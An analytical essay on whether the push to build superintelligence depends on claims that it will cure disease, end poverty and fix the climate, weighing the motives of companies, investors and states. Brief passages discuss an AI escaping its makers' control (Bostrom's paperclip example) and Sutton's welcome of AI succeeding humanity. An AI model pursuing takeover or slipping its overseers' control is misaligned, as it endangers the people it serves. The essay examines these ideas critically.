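# Whether the pursuit of superintelligence can be separated from the claim that AI will solve humanity's most pressing problems

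## What superintelligence is and what is promised of it

Superintelligence is a hypothetical intellect much smarter than the best humans in practically every field, including science, general wisdom and social skill. Several of the world's largest technology companies are trying to build one. Some of their leaders say it will cure disease, end poverty and fix the climate, and at least one philosopher made similar claims before OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic existed. Critics say these promises mainly help the companies justify current actions such as building data centres, accepting higher emissions and resisting regulation. Defenders say something so consequential deserves serious long-term concern even if its benefits are uncertain.

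People on both sides often conflate the pursuit of superintelligence with its promise. The pursuit is the deliberate effort by companies and states to build superintelligence. The promise is the claim that superintelligence will solve humanity's most pressing problems, such as disease, poverty and climate change. Whether the two can be separated depends a good deal on what is promised, and the people making the promise have worded it in quite different ways.

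### The basic terms

Artificial intelligence (AI) is machines doing work that would otherwise take human intelligence. Today these machines are mostly software trained on large amounts of data. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans across most cognitive tasks. Writers on the subject often treat it as the step before superintelligence, though they have never agreed on a test for AGI.

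*Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003), gives the usual definition of superintelligence, an intellect that "vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field". It could run on one computer, a network of them, or even cultured brain tissue, but its abilities must be broad. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion in 1997, does not qualify because it could only play chess. The scientific community can do things that no single person can, but it does not qualify either, because it is too loosely joined to count as one intellect, and nobody can hold a conversation with it. By the same standard, an AI that designed better drugs than any chemist but could do nothing else would not be a superintelligence, even if its drugs cured many diseases.

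Bostrom thought such a system would differ from earlier technologies in several ways. Copying it would cost almost nothing beyond the hardware. It could improve its own code and design better computers for itself, so AI might go from roughly human level to superintelligence in days rather than years. It would also be able to make its own plans, which is why Bostrom preferred to think of it as an agent rather than a tool. Its goals need not resemble human ones. In the paper's example, a superintelligence whose only goal is to manufacture paperclips turns first the earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories.

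Such an outcome is an existential catastrophe. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Bostrom (2009) describes existential risks as an especially severe subset of the catastrophes that people have predicted. The term appears on both sides of the argument about superintelligence because Bostrom saw superintelligence as both a possible cause of existential catastrophe and a possible defence against other causes.

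### Who is building it, and how near it looks

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic lead the pursuit of superintelligence. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025), a scenario of how AI might develop, noted that the heads of all three had predicted AGI within five years. It also quoted Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who had written that the company was aiming at "superintelligence in the true sense of the word". The goal also appears in the names of newer organisations: Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever started in 2024, and Meta Superintelligence Labs, which Meta set up a year later.

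The best-known measure of their progress is the time horizon, introduced in 2025 by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. As *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. For each AI model, it then fits a curve relating the chance of success on a task to the time a human needs for it. The time horizon is the task length at which the model's predicted chance of success is 50 per cent. It measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long an AI can work unattended. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model of early 2025, had a horizon of about an hour, and Claude Opus 4.5, from late that year, had one of more than five hours. METR estimated that the horizon doubled roughly every seven months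 from 2019 to 2025, but every 131 days for models since 2023. By May 2026, METR was warning that its tasks could no longer reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

In November 2026, METR published new results from longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but that models remain weaker at work that takes judgement than at coding. METR's staff asked models to design new AI evaluations and found none of the designs useful, though they rated the newest models "borderline above the bar" on such tasks, up from "clearly below the bar" a year before. On the recent evidence, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project,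 the group behind *AI 2027*, expect in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows the work a good deal. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that before 2028 AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks, which comes close to Bostrom's definition of superintelligence.

Much of this rests on one document, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. Outsiders can check little of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The forecasters Lifland and Kokotajlo have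 also overestimated the pace of progress before. Their *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75 per cent.

One can accept METR's estimate and still doubt that superintelligence will soon follow. Tom Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, agrees that AI will soon automate AI research but calls a runaway from there to superintelligence "far from inevitable", because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still hold progress back. Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, disputes the measurements themselves. Naam compared horizons extrapolated from METR's data with data from inside OpenAI and Google on real work. At 80 per cent reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41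 times longer than Google's. A reanalysis of METR's data by ErnestScribbler (2026), *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found a similar but smaller weakness. The doubling time barely changed under different assumptions, but the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 either way. Some researchers, among them Gebru and Bender, in *「超知能」近づく？* ("Is 'superintelligence' near?"), reject the idea that superintelligence is close as company hype. The measurements best support a claim of very fast improvement at well-specified work with checkable answers. Any arrival date for an intellect superior in practically every field is still a forecast, though predicting one within a few years is no longer eccentric.

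### How the promise took shape

The oldest well-known version is from 1965, when the British mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, published "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine". Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines, which could do the same in turn, leading to an "intelligence explosion". The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell humans how to keep it under control. People who repeat the line often omit that condition. Good also claimed, at the start of the paper, that human survival depended on building such a machine early.

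The 1965 argument is about invention in general, and in 2003 Bostrom connected it to a list of human problems. Bostrom argued that a superintelligence would be better at science and engineering than any human, and possibly better than all humans together. Progress in every other field would therefore speed up, and the superintelligence would quickly develop almost any technology that people can now foresee. Bostrom considered the most important of these to be mature molecular manufacturing, a form of nanotechnology that builds things by placing molecules exactly. It would lead to very powerful computers, space travel, an end to ageing and disease, and weapons probably able to disarm a nuclear power. Bostrom found it hard to think of a problem that superintelligence could not solve "or at least help us solve", and wrote that it could eliminate "disease, poverty, environmental destruction,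 unnecessary suffering of all kinds".

That last claim is about capability, and it depends on the nanotechnology. Bostrom treated whether a superintelligence would use the capability as a separate question, which depended on the goals its makers gave it. They might make a mistake, as in the paperclip case. They might produce a false utopia that looks desirable but has irreversibly lost something essential. Or they might build it to serve only themselves or whoever commissioned it. Bostrom nevertheless argued for building it "with great care, as soon as possible". He reasoned that if superintelligence is feasible, somebody will probably build it eventually, so humanity will have to take that gamble anyway. Building it before dangerous nanotechnology arrives may remove the danger from nanotechnology, whereas humanity would otherwise have to survive both. Bostrom was therefore already using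 the promise as a reason for speed in 2003, in a philosophy paper with no company's funding at stake.

DeepMind, founded in London in 2010 and bought by Google in 2014, turned the idea into a corporate aim. Demis Hassabis, its co-founder and head, has described a two-step plan to solve intelligence and then use that to solve everything else. The plan is a statement of purpose, not strictly a prediction, and it gives no date or list of problems. But the second step makes sense only to someone who believes something like Good's argument, that a lack of intelligence is what keeps every other problem from being solved.

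In the September 2024 essay "The Intelligence Age", Altman wrote that superintelligence might come in "a few thousand days" and that it could take longer, but was confident that it would come. He predicted that fixing the climate, founding a space colony and discovering all of physics would gradually become commonplace, whereas Bostrom had written about what a superintelligence would be capable of. Altman did not hedge this prediction, but he did expect that the story would not be wholly positive and that jobs would be disrupted. He also warned that without enough chips and energy, AI would become a scarce resource that wars are fought over and mostly a tool for the rich. A year later, he suggested that ten gigawatts of computing might be enough to find a cure for cancer.

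Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published the most detailed version of this promise, "Machines of Loving Grace", in October 2024. Amodei avoids the word "superintelligence" and instead describes "powerful AI" that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields, can work alone on a task for days or weeks, and runs in millions of copies. Amodei calls this "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". Such a system may fall short of Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, in which case Amodei expects a less capable system to deliver some of what people now expect from superintelligence. The central prediction is that powerful AI would compress fifty to a hundred years of progress in biology into five to ten. Amodei thinks it would likely prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious disease, eliminate most cancer, and perhaps double the human lifespan.

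Amodei is also the most explicit of these writers about what he is unsure of. His essay describes a world in which things go right, but he argues that even a country of geniuses would have to wait for experiments, missing data and human institutions. In discussing poverty, he is less confident that AI can deal with inequality and economic growth than that it can invent technologies, because economies depend so heavily on what people allow and do. He presents growth of 20 per cent a year in the developing world as a dream scenario, not an expectation. On climate change, he expects AI to improve technologies such as clean energy and the removal of carbon from the air, which is a smaller claim than that AI will fix the climate.

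### The four parts of the promise

The claim that superintelligence "will solve disease" combines four claims. Take a drug that would stop Alzheimer's disease. The first claim, *ability*, is that a superintelligence could design the drug. The second, *execution*, is that people would test, approve and manufacture it and get it into clinics, or that the superintelligence would arrange this itself. The third, *timing*, is that the drug would arrive soon enough to help the people or avert the harm in question. The fourth, *sharing*, is that it would reach the patients who need it, including those who cannot pay.

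The whole promise is true only if all four parts are. In the language of probability, with A, E, T and S for the parts in that order:

$$P(\text{promise}) = P(A)\times P(E\mid A)\times P(T\mid A,E)\times P(S\mid A,E,T)$$

where each factor is the chance of one part given that the parts before it hold. Someone who puts every factor at 80 per cent, which sounds like optimism, is committed to a chance of about 41 per cent for the whole. The numbers are only an illustration, and the factors will differ from problem to problem. A mathematical proof needs almost no execution once somebody has found it. A new energy system needs a great deal.

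Good's argument mainly supports ability. Its condition that the machine be docile also bears on execution, because a machine that humans cannot control might be able to find the cure but do something else. Bostrom argued for ability at length but treated sharing as a duty, saying that all humans, and probably many other sentient creatures, should get a significant share of the benefits. If those benefits were vast enough, Bostrom reasoned, even a tiny share would secure a very long and very good life, so making sure that everyone gets something matters more than the exact proportions. That reasoning makes sharing desirable but doesn't show that whoever controls the machine would share. Altman makes sharing depend on the supply of chips and energy. Amodei is most confident about ability in biology and least confident that poor countries would catch up.

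The AI Futures Project's forecasts cover the wait until superintelligence exists, but not the further wait until its solutions take effect. Even if the forecasts are right and AI surpasses the top experts before 2028, a new drug could still need years of trials, and anything that requires rebuilding power grids could take longer. The case for superintelligence also depends on how soon the same solutions would have arrived without it. A cure that superintelligence delivers in 2040 adds less to that case if human researchers with ordinary AI would have had it by 2042.

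## Four ways the pursuit and the promise could come apart

Because the pursuit is an activity and the promise is a belief, one could exist without the other in several ways. *Separation in logic* means someone can pursue superintelligence and reject the promise without contradicting themselves. *Separation in motive* means investors, states and others would continue the pursuit if they stopped believing the promise. *Separation in justification* means the pursuit would still be justified, given its costs and risks, if the promise were false. *Separation in practice* means people can get the promised benefits without building superintelligence.

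Each kind of separation requires different evidence. Separation in logic depends on consistency, which anyone can check by reasoning. Separation in motive depends on facts about particular people and institutions. Separation in justification depends on ethics and estimates of risk, and separation in practice depends on medicine, economics and engineering.

The pursuit and the promise may be separable in one of these ways but not in another. Suppose a chemist joins an AI company only because her father has Alzheimer's disease and she thinks superintelligence will cure it. Her colleague joined for the salary and thinks the talk of cures is nonsense. His position is consistent, so the pursuit and the promise are separable in logic. But the chemist would leave if she came to agree with him, so in her case they are not separable in motive.

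Suppose the promise is false and everybody at the company knows it, but they all stay because the shares keep rising. Separation in motive holds for them, but that doesn't settle whether they ought to stay, particularly if their work carries an existential risk for people who own no shares. Conversely, if superintelligence could do nothing about disease, poverty or the climate but would reliably deflect large asteroids, building it might be justified, and investors might still leave because nobody has found a good way to charge for deflecting asteroids.

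Separation in practice is also independent of the other kinds. If an AI that could only do chemistry designed an Alzheimer's drug, patients would benefit without superintelligence, even though a superintelligence might also have found the drug and companies might keep trying to build one. If only a superintelligence could design the drug, it would not follow that anyone should build one, since the risk might outweigh the benefit of the cure.

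One consistent example is enough to show that the pursuit and the promise are logically separable, and the colleague with the salary is one. The separation has one small limit, because someone who expects to build a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense cannot consistently expect it to be worse at designing drugs than today's chemists. That commits them to a little of the promise about ability, and to nothing about execution, timing or sharing. But even an intellect better than every human at medicinal chemistry could fail to stop Alzheimer's, a disease no human has been able to stop.

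### Money, power and rivals

Separation in motive is harder to judge because it depends on what people would do in a situation that hasn't arisen. Their public reasons may also not be their real ones. Still, those stated reasons show how much of the promise they would have to keep believing.

Profit looks like the simplest alternative motive for pursuing superintelligence. In July 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia bought a stake in Safe Superintelligence (SSI), Sutskever's company. *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) describes a business with no product, no revenue and a valuation of $32 billion. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Sutskever in November 2025 how SSI would make money, he replied that it was concentrating on research and that the answer "will reveal itself". Investors who accept that answer are not funding a solution to any specific problem. Nvidia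 may not need SSI to succeed, because the deal gives SSI access to Nvidia's newest computing platform and SSI plans to increase its computing power tenfold within a year, presumably by using a lot of Nvidia's chips.

Most investors need somebody to pay in the end. *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (Lindsay, 2025) cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that investment in American data centres will reach $3 trillion by 2029. A 10 per cent return on that would be $300 billion a year. Some of that money is for running today's AI rather than pursuing superintelligence, but anyone who expects such a return must think that AI will do a great deal that customers want and can afford. That requires a belief in ability and in a fair amount of execution, but not in sharing. For example, an Alzheimer's drug would sell very well in rich countries with many old people, whereas a new malaria drug for people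 living on two dollars a day would not.

Investors may also be paying for a lead. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes a pitch deck in which Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". The pitch is about beating competitors and would work as well for a company whose AI cured no diseases. But a permanent lead is worth paying for only in a valuable market, so an investor who likes the pitch still has to think the technology will be able to do a lot.

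States have a similar reason, with higher stakes. In the foreword to the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), President Trump called unchallenged global dominance a "national security imperative" and wrote that breakthroughs in technologies such as AI could "reshape the global balance of power". These statements are about AI in general. Official American language has since become a less reliable guide to who wants superintelligence in Bostrom's sense. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), Trump signed an executive order in September 2026 to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", so an official who now speaks of leading the world in Super Intelligence may be referring to chatbots.

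Amadori and colleagues describe, without endorsing, the argument for a military race to superintelligence proper, which they call the dominance doctrine. According to the doctrine, AI will take over AI research, and any lead will then grow at an increasing rate. The leader will use its AI to develop weapons and defences that nobody else has, such as coordinated drone swarms, cyberattacks that disable an enemy's ability to retaliate, and missile defences that undermine nuclear deterrence. It can then disarm its rivals with little harm to itself, or force them to shut down their AI programmes, and stay dominant indefinitely. The doctrine also assumes that whoever builds superintelligence can control it.

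A state that wants to win the race to superintelligence must believe that the technology will be extremely powerful. It must believe in ability and also in execution, at least for weapons, which a government can test and approve itself. It need not believe that anyone will use the same technology to reduce poverty. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher and one of the doctrine's best-known proponents, relies on more of the promise. In a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, he proposes that once the United States is clearly going to win, it should offer China and other adversaries a deal. They would accept limits on the technology, and in return the United States would leave their internal affairs alone and share "the peaceful benefits of superintelligence". He expects them to accept partly because they will know they have lost. But the offer to share is worth making only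 if the peaceful benefits are real and the adversaries want them, so the deal still depends in part on the promise.

Companies also cite fear of rivals as a reason to pursue superintelligence. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues for slowing AI development but calls stopping it infeasible and undesirable. His three reasons are that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that AI can be built safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed the last of these. The first reason seems like it could hold even without the promise that AI will solve humanity's most pressing problems, because it requires only that somebody else would go ahead.

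That other party needs a motive, though. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, trace this kind of argument to a 1993 paper that Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science fiction writer, wrote for NASA. Vinge reasoned that superintelligent machines offered so much to gain that people would stop at nothing to make them first. Lindsay recounts that Henry Kissinger, Craig Mundie and Eric Schmidt made much the same assumption about states in a more recent book. They argued that states would rush to have such a machine first because it could outthink and outfight humans. Fisher and Severini point out that the belief reinforces itself, since people who expect AI to transform society feel pressure to move first.

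The prospect of power drives such a race much more than the prospect of cures. If China cured Alzheimer's first, Americans could buy the pills, and would lose only some money and pride. If China first acquired weapons that could disable America's nuclear forces, they might lose a great deal more. Even a government that sees only one chance in ten that superintelligence would decide a war may be unwilling to come second. But a government that was sure superintelligence would be useless in war and business could let its rival have it, whatever the rival believed. The fear of rivals therefore depends on taking superintelligence's abilities seriously, but it doesn't require much confidence in them or any expectation that the benefits will be shared.

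Some people go further and speak of advanced AI as coming whatever anybody does. The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever believes AI will shape everyone's life* quotes Sutskever telling an audience at the University of Toronto that AI would affect them all "whether you like it or not". Inevitability alone is a poor reason to build something, since it would arrive without the builder's help. The builder needs a further reason, either that it matters who gets there first, which is Amodei's view, or that the result is welcome in itself.

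### Curiosity, successors and personal power

Richard Sutton thinks it is welcome. He won the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, for work on reinforcement learning, in which software learns from trial and reward. Faggella's *Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place* identifies him as a research scientist at Keen Technologies, an AGI lab, so he also takes part in the pursuit himself.

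Richard Sutton's reasons for pursuing superintelligence begin with scientific curiosity. *Richard Sutton's AI Week Keynote* (2022), published by Amii, the Alberta research institute where he is an adviser, reports that he urged his audience to stay focused on understanding intelligence "well enough to create (or become) beings of greater intelligence". A person with this motive could keep working even after learning that superintelligence would never cure anybody. Of all the motives for the pursuit, curiosity depends least on the promise. But it attracts little funding, because training a large model takes a great many chips, and the people who pay for them generally want something besides understanding.

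Sutton's other reason is that he looks forward to AI taking over from humanity. In September 2025 he gave Patel a four-step argument that succession, either to AI or to humans augmented by it, is inevitable. First, no government or organisation speaks for humanity as a whole, and there is no consensus about how to run the world. Second, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works. Third, they will not stop at the human level. Fourth, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power over time. In a talk a few months later, *The future of AI* (Sutton, 2026), he recommended that people embrace AI as the next big step in the universe's development, with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

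Even if all four steps are right, they show only that power will pass to something more intelligent, not that this would be good. Patel accepted the steps but raised this objection. The Nazis were human, Patel said, and people would still worry about handing power to a future generation of Nazis, so calling AIs our offspring does not settle whether to welcome them. Sutton answered that most people have never had much influence over who controls states or atom bombs, and that he is open to change because he considers the present situation "pretty bad". He also wanted change to be voluntary, but did not explain how an inevitable succession could be voluntary for those who object to it.

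Sutton does make a promise of a sort. At the National University of Singapore, he predicted that creating superintelligent agents would take several decades and would be an "unalloyed good" for the world, NUS News reports. But the beneficiaries may be humanity's machine successors, and the prediction would hold if they flourished while people still got Alzheimer's. On human flourishing, he told an audience in Shanghai that it and AI both come from "decentralized cooperation", according to the Shanghai government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025). That is a view about how people and machines should organise themselves, which is different from claiming that a sufficiently intelligent machine will solve the world's problems.

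Mark Zuckerberg's letter of July 2025, Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, is also about decentralisation, though it mentions products more. Zuckerberg is "extremely optimistic" that superintelligence will speed up human progress, but thinks it "perhaps even more important" that it could give individuals the power to pursue their own aims. Everyone would have a personal superintelligence to help them create things, have adventures and be better friends. By contrast, he says, others in the industry want to direct superintelligence centrally towards automating all valuable work and leave humanity living on a dole.

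Zuckerberg returns to the promise within a few lines, writing that people pursuing their individual aspirations is how humanity has always expanded "prosperity, science, health, and culture". People with better assistants would presumably reduce disease and poverty. This version is weaker because nobody commits to curing anything. It also reverses the order of the investor's version, since sharing comes first and the solutions follow from it. It suits some problems better than others. A diabetic could use a personal superintelligence to manage her illness, but climate change comes largely from billions of people pursuing their individual aspirations with the energy available to them, and it is hard to see why giving each of them a more capable assistant would reduce emissions.

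Safe Superintelligence (SSI) leaves out the promise. The founders' statement on its website describes "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence", and calls building it the most important technical problem of our time. It doesn't mention disease, poverty, the climate, or any other purpose for the product. Sequoia Capital, one of SSI's investors, repeats the line on its own page and adds no purpose either. Judged by these public statements alone, SSI would be the clearest case of pursuing superintelligence without claiming that it will solve humanity's problems.

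Sutskever's record makes that doubtful. In July 2023, while still at OpenAI, he and his colleague Jan Leike wrote that superintelligence could help "solve many of the world's most important problems", but could also be very dangerous, as Fortune (2023) reported. In a short film that the Guardian released that November, he said that AI would solve unemployment, disease and poverty while creating new problems. Two years later he was more guarded, telling Patel that very rapid economic growth was possible and that he saw "a lot of value" in powerful AI being out in the world, which was one reason he might drop the plan to release nothing before superintelligence. By August 2026 SSI had raised $7 billion and might have been about to unveil a first product, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026). The statement on SSI's website is largely a recruitment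 notice, and it may leave out the promise because engineers who apply to a company called Safe Superintelligence have probably heard it already.

### A superintelligence that solves none of the problems

A thought experiment can separate these motives further. Suppose a proof convinces everyone that superintelligence would be safe and very capable but would solve none of humanity's most pressing problems. Safe means it never escapes its owners' control, though they may still use it against one another. Capable means it writes software, runs companies, designs weapons and proves theorems better than any human. Disease, poverty and climate change continue just as they would have without it.

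It is hard to imagine an intellect that is better than every biologist but useless against disease. The promise could fail for lack of ability if the remaining diseases are beyond any intellect to cure. Or the superintelligence might design drugs that nobody ever gets through trials, or that only a handful of billionaires can afford. The reason for the failure matters to investors, who could still make money if only billionaires bought the drugs, but not if no drugs could be designed.

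The chemist with the sick father would resign, and so would anyone else who joined only for the cures. Amodei is a harder case. He writes in the same November 2026 essay that he started out as a biologist seeking treatments for diseases that had affected his family and himself, and moved into AI in 2014 because he thought it would eventually speed up that work more than anything else. If he had known of the proof then, he might never have moved. The great benefits, one of his present reasons against stopping, would mostly disappear. Building AI safely would be certain rather than just possible, but that would only permit him to continue, without giving him a reason to. Much of Anthropic's original aim of making the whole industry safer would lapse too, since nobody could lose control of a superintelligence. His remaining reasons would be authoritarian states and the misuse of AI. He would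 probably continue, and would have to tell the public that Anthropic was building superintelligence mainly to keep the wrong people from having it first. He already says something close to that, but alongside his other reasons.

OpenAI would probably continue as well, though Altman could no longer predict that fixing the climate will become commonplace. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman want the labs to agree on limits to how intelligent AI becomes, with safeguards before each increase. A proof of safety would remove much of the reason for those limits, so OpenAI might even speed up. But it would have to present superintelligence as an excellent commercial product and ask people to accept its data centres on that basis.

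Investors would lose the business they expected in medicine and energy but keep what they expected from software, finance, entertainment and defence. Some would sell. The rest would have the least to explain, because they could talk about returns. Zuckerberg would need to cut "prosperity" and "health" from his letter but could keep the part about smart glasses. Sutton could give the same talk, and SSI could leave its website unchanged, though Sutskever might be less motivated.

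States would be the most likely to continue, because the proof would not make the weapons less useful. Their public case would rest on security, as much of it does now, but they would have less reason for optimism. When Trump signed an accord with the AI companies in September 2026, Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Lindsay, who thinks AGI has almost no chance of arriving soon, observes that dreams of an AI paradise and nightmares of an AI apocalypse are both useful for selling AI products and policies. With the paradise disproved and the machine known to be controllable, the main remaining nightmare would be that someone else owned it.

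The result changes completely if the proof also shows that superintelligence would be useless in war and at work. States would then have no advantage to race for and no reason to fear that a rival would get there first. Investors would have no customers, and Zuckerberg would have no useful superintelligence to put in smart glasses. Sutton and people who are merely curious would still want to continue, though probably with only as much computing power as a university could fund. Almost everyone who would continue after the original proof would do so because they believe superintelligence would be extraordinarily capable, and everything else in the promise depends on that capability too.

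So the pursuit can easily be separated from the promise in logic, but its backers' motives only partly allow it. Most of the powerful backers could give up the idea that superintelligence will help the sick and the poor and still pursue it, but very few could do so without believing that it will be able to do remarkable things. Without the promise, the pursuit would lose some of its staff, some of its money and its most attractive public argument, though we can only guess how much it would shrink. The backers' willingness to carry on doesn't show that they should, or that anyone needs a superintelligence to get the Alzheimer's drug.

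## How the promise is used to justify decisions made now

People also cite the promise to justify things more immediate than superintelligence, such as a new data centre, the gas turbines that power it, or a decision to leave AI unregulated. They rarely set out their reasoning in full, but it usually takes the same form. Call it the *argument from the promise*:

1. A problem is grave, and present efforts to solve it are failing.
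2. Superintelligence would solve it.
3. This decision brings superintelligence nearer.
4. No safer or cheaper route offers as much.
5. The expected gain outweighs the costs, including the costs to people who did not agree to them.

If all five premises are true, the decision is justified.

The argument isn't silly. Cancer kills about ten million people a year, or roughly 27,000 a day. If a superintelligence would end those deaths, and a new data centre would bring superintelligence one day closer, the data centre would save about 27,000 lives. Even at a 1 per cent chance the expected gain is 270 lives, and most people would put up with an ugly building for that. In general,

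$$\text{expected lives saved} = p \times d \times L$$

where *p* is the chance that superintelligence would solve the problem, *d* is the number of days by which the decision brings the solution forward, and *L* is the number of people who die of the problem each day. People who use the argument talk a lot about *L*, which is large and which nobody disputes. They say much less about *d*, and if *d* is zero the data centre saves nobody, however terrible cancer is. Even a large gain also has to beat the costs, and whatever else the same money could have done.

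### Schmidt, Altman and Andreessen

In October 2024, an interviewer asked Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, whether the world could meet AI's demand for energy and still keep to its climate goals. According to ITPro, Schmidt replied that "we're not going to hit the climate goals anyway", because people are not organised to do it, and that he would "rather bet on AI solving the problem than constraining it". TechSpot quotes him as saying that AI's enormous needs would swamp any gains from saving energy.

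Schmidt acknowledged the uncertainty by calling it a bet, but he was less clear about which problem AI would solve. He may have meant climate change, as the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, understands him. Or he may have meant AI's own electricity use, since he also expected companies to become more efficient to avoid large power bills. In that case AI would be solving a problem it had caused, and the climate would be no better off than before. Elsayed-Ali (2025) grouped Schmidt's bet with Altman's talk of "fixing the climate" and called such predictions wildly optimistic. In *Eric Schmidt's Risky Bet on AI and Climate Change*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the industry, asked the more basic question of whether AI is valuable enough to society to justify the bet, even if it might succeed.

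In a September 2025 blog post called "Abundant Intelligence", Altman wrote that AI with ten gigawatts of computing might be able to work out how to cure cancer, or how to give every student on earth a personal tutor. Anyone without enough computing power would have to choose between the two, he wrote, and "no one wants to make that choice, so let's go build". In the next paragraph he proposed a factory that would produce a gigawatt of AI infrastructure every week.

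At that rate OpenAI would have enough computing for the cancer cure after ten weeks and for the tutors after twenty. By the end of a year it would have 52 gigawatts, and Altman names no problem that the other 32 would solve. He does give another reason to build when he discusses financing, writing that more computing is "the literal key to increasing revenue". He also writes "maybe" about the cure but not about the plan to build. And working out how to cure cancer is only the ability part of the promise, since hospitals would still have to treat people.

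Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm invests in AI companies, used the promise to argue against slowing AI development. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023), he called AI a "universal problem solver" and wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives". He argued that if people prevent an AI from existing, the deaths it would have prevented are a form of murder. His examples of what AI could fix were car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in wars. In January 2026, the firm reposted a 2023 podcast in which its founders, Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, discuss the essay, so it presumably still supports the argument.

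Andreessen's claim that "any" slowdown of AI will cause deaths is too broad. Slowing down an AI that designs drugs might well lead to deaths, but slowing down one that makes entertainment videos probably wouldn't. In Fortune (2023), a critic asked whether anybody was seriously calling for slower AI in science and medicine, and what Andreessen had to say about the lives that AI could end. Those lives should be counted too. If a month of extra testing stops an AI from helping somebody make a pathogen, the delay saves lives. It is also hard to see why the charge of murder would apply only to people who slow AI down, and not to anyone who invests in a video app with money that could have bought mosquito nets.

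Governments use the argument too. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* predicts that AI will help Americans discover new materials, make new drugs and find new ways to harness energy. It then recommends exempting data centres from some environmental reviews, arguing that the permitting system makes it almost impossible to build them fast enough, and promises to keep rejecting "radical climate dogma". These predicted benefits are only part of the case, because the plan is mainly about beating China and other rivals. But it still uses the prospect of new drugs and energy to justify loosening permit rules now, much as Altman uses the prospect of curing cancer to justify building gigawatts of computing capacity.

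Google's executives have made the argument more carefully. In December 2023, its chief sustainability officer, Brandt, and the global chair of Boston Consulting Group, Lesser, wrote that enabling AI through smart policy might prove "one of the most impactful climate actions we can take today" (Brandt and Lesser, 2023). In *AI's Potential for the Planet (and Beyond)*, Vahdat, Gomes and colleagues (2026) write that realising AI's benefits requires investment in data centres, which need more electricity and water, and that the environmental benefits "will vastly outweigh" the downsides. Unlike Schmidt, they add that AI has to be developed responsibly and that success is not guaranteed.

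### Whether present efforts are failing

Climate change is the easiest case in which to argue that present efforts are failing. In 2025 the United Nations Environment Programme projected about 2.8 degrees Celsius of warming this century under current policies, although countries had agreed in Paris to stay well below 2. Schmidt was probably right that the world will miss its goals. But a decade earlier the projections were 3 to 3.5 degrees, so the efforts have achieved something. Missing the goals is also no reason to stop cutting emissions, because each extra tonne of carbon dioxide adds to the warming.

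Cancer is a weaker example of failure. According to the American Cancer Society, the death rate from cancer in the United States has fallen by about a third since 1991, thanks to less smoking, earlier detection and better treatment. Altman could reasonably reply that this is too slow, and that his argument holds as long as present efforts are slower than superintelligence would be. But that makes the argument less urgent. A desperate gamble may be sensible if nothing else works, but if present efforts are working slowly, it has to do better than they would.

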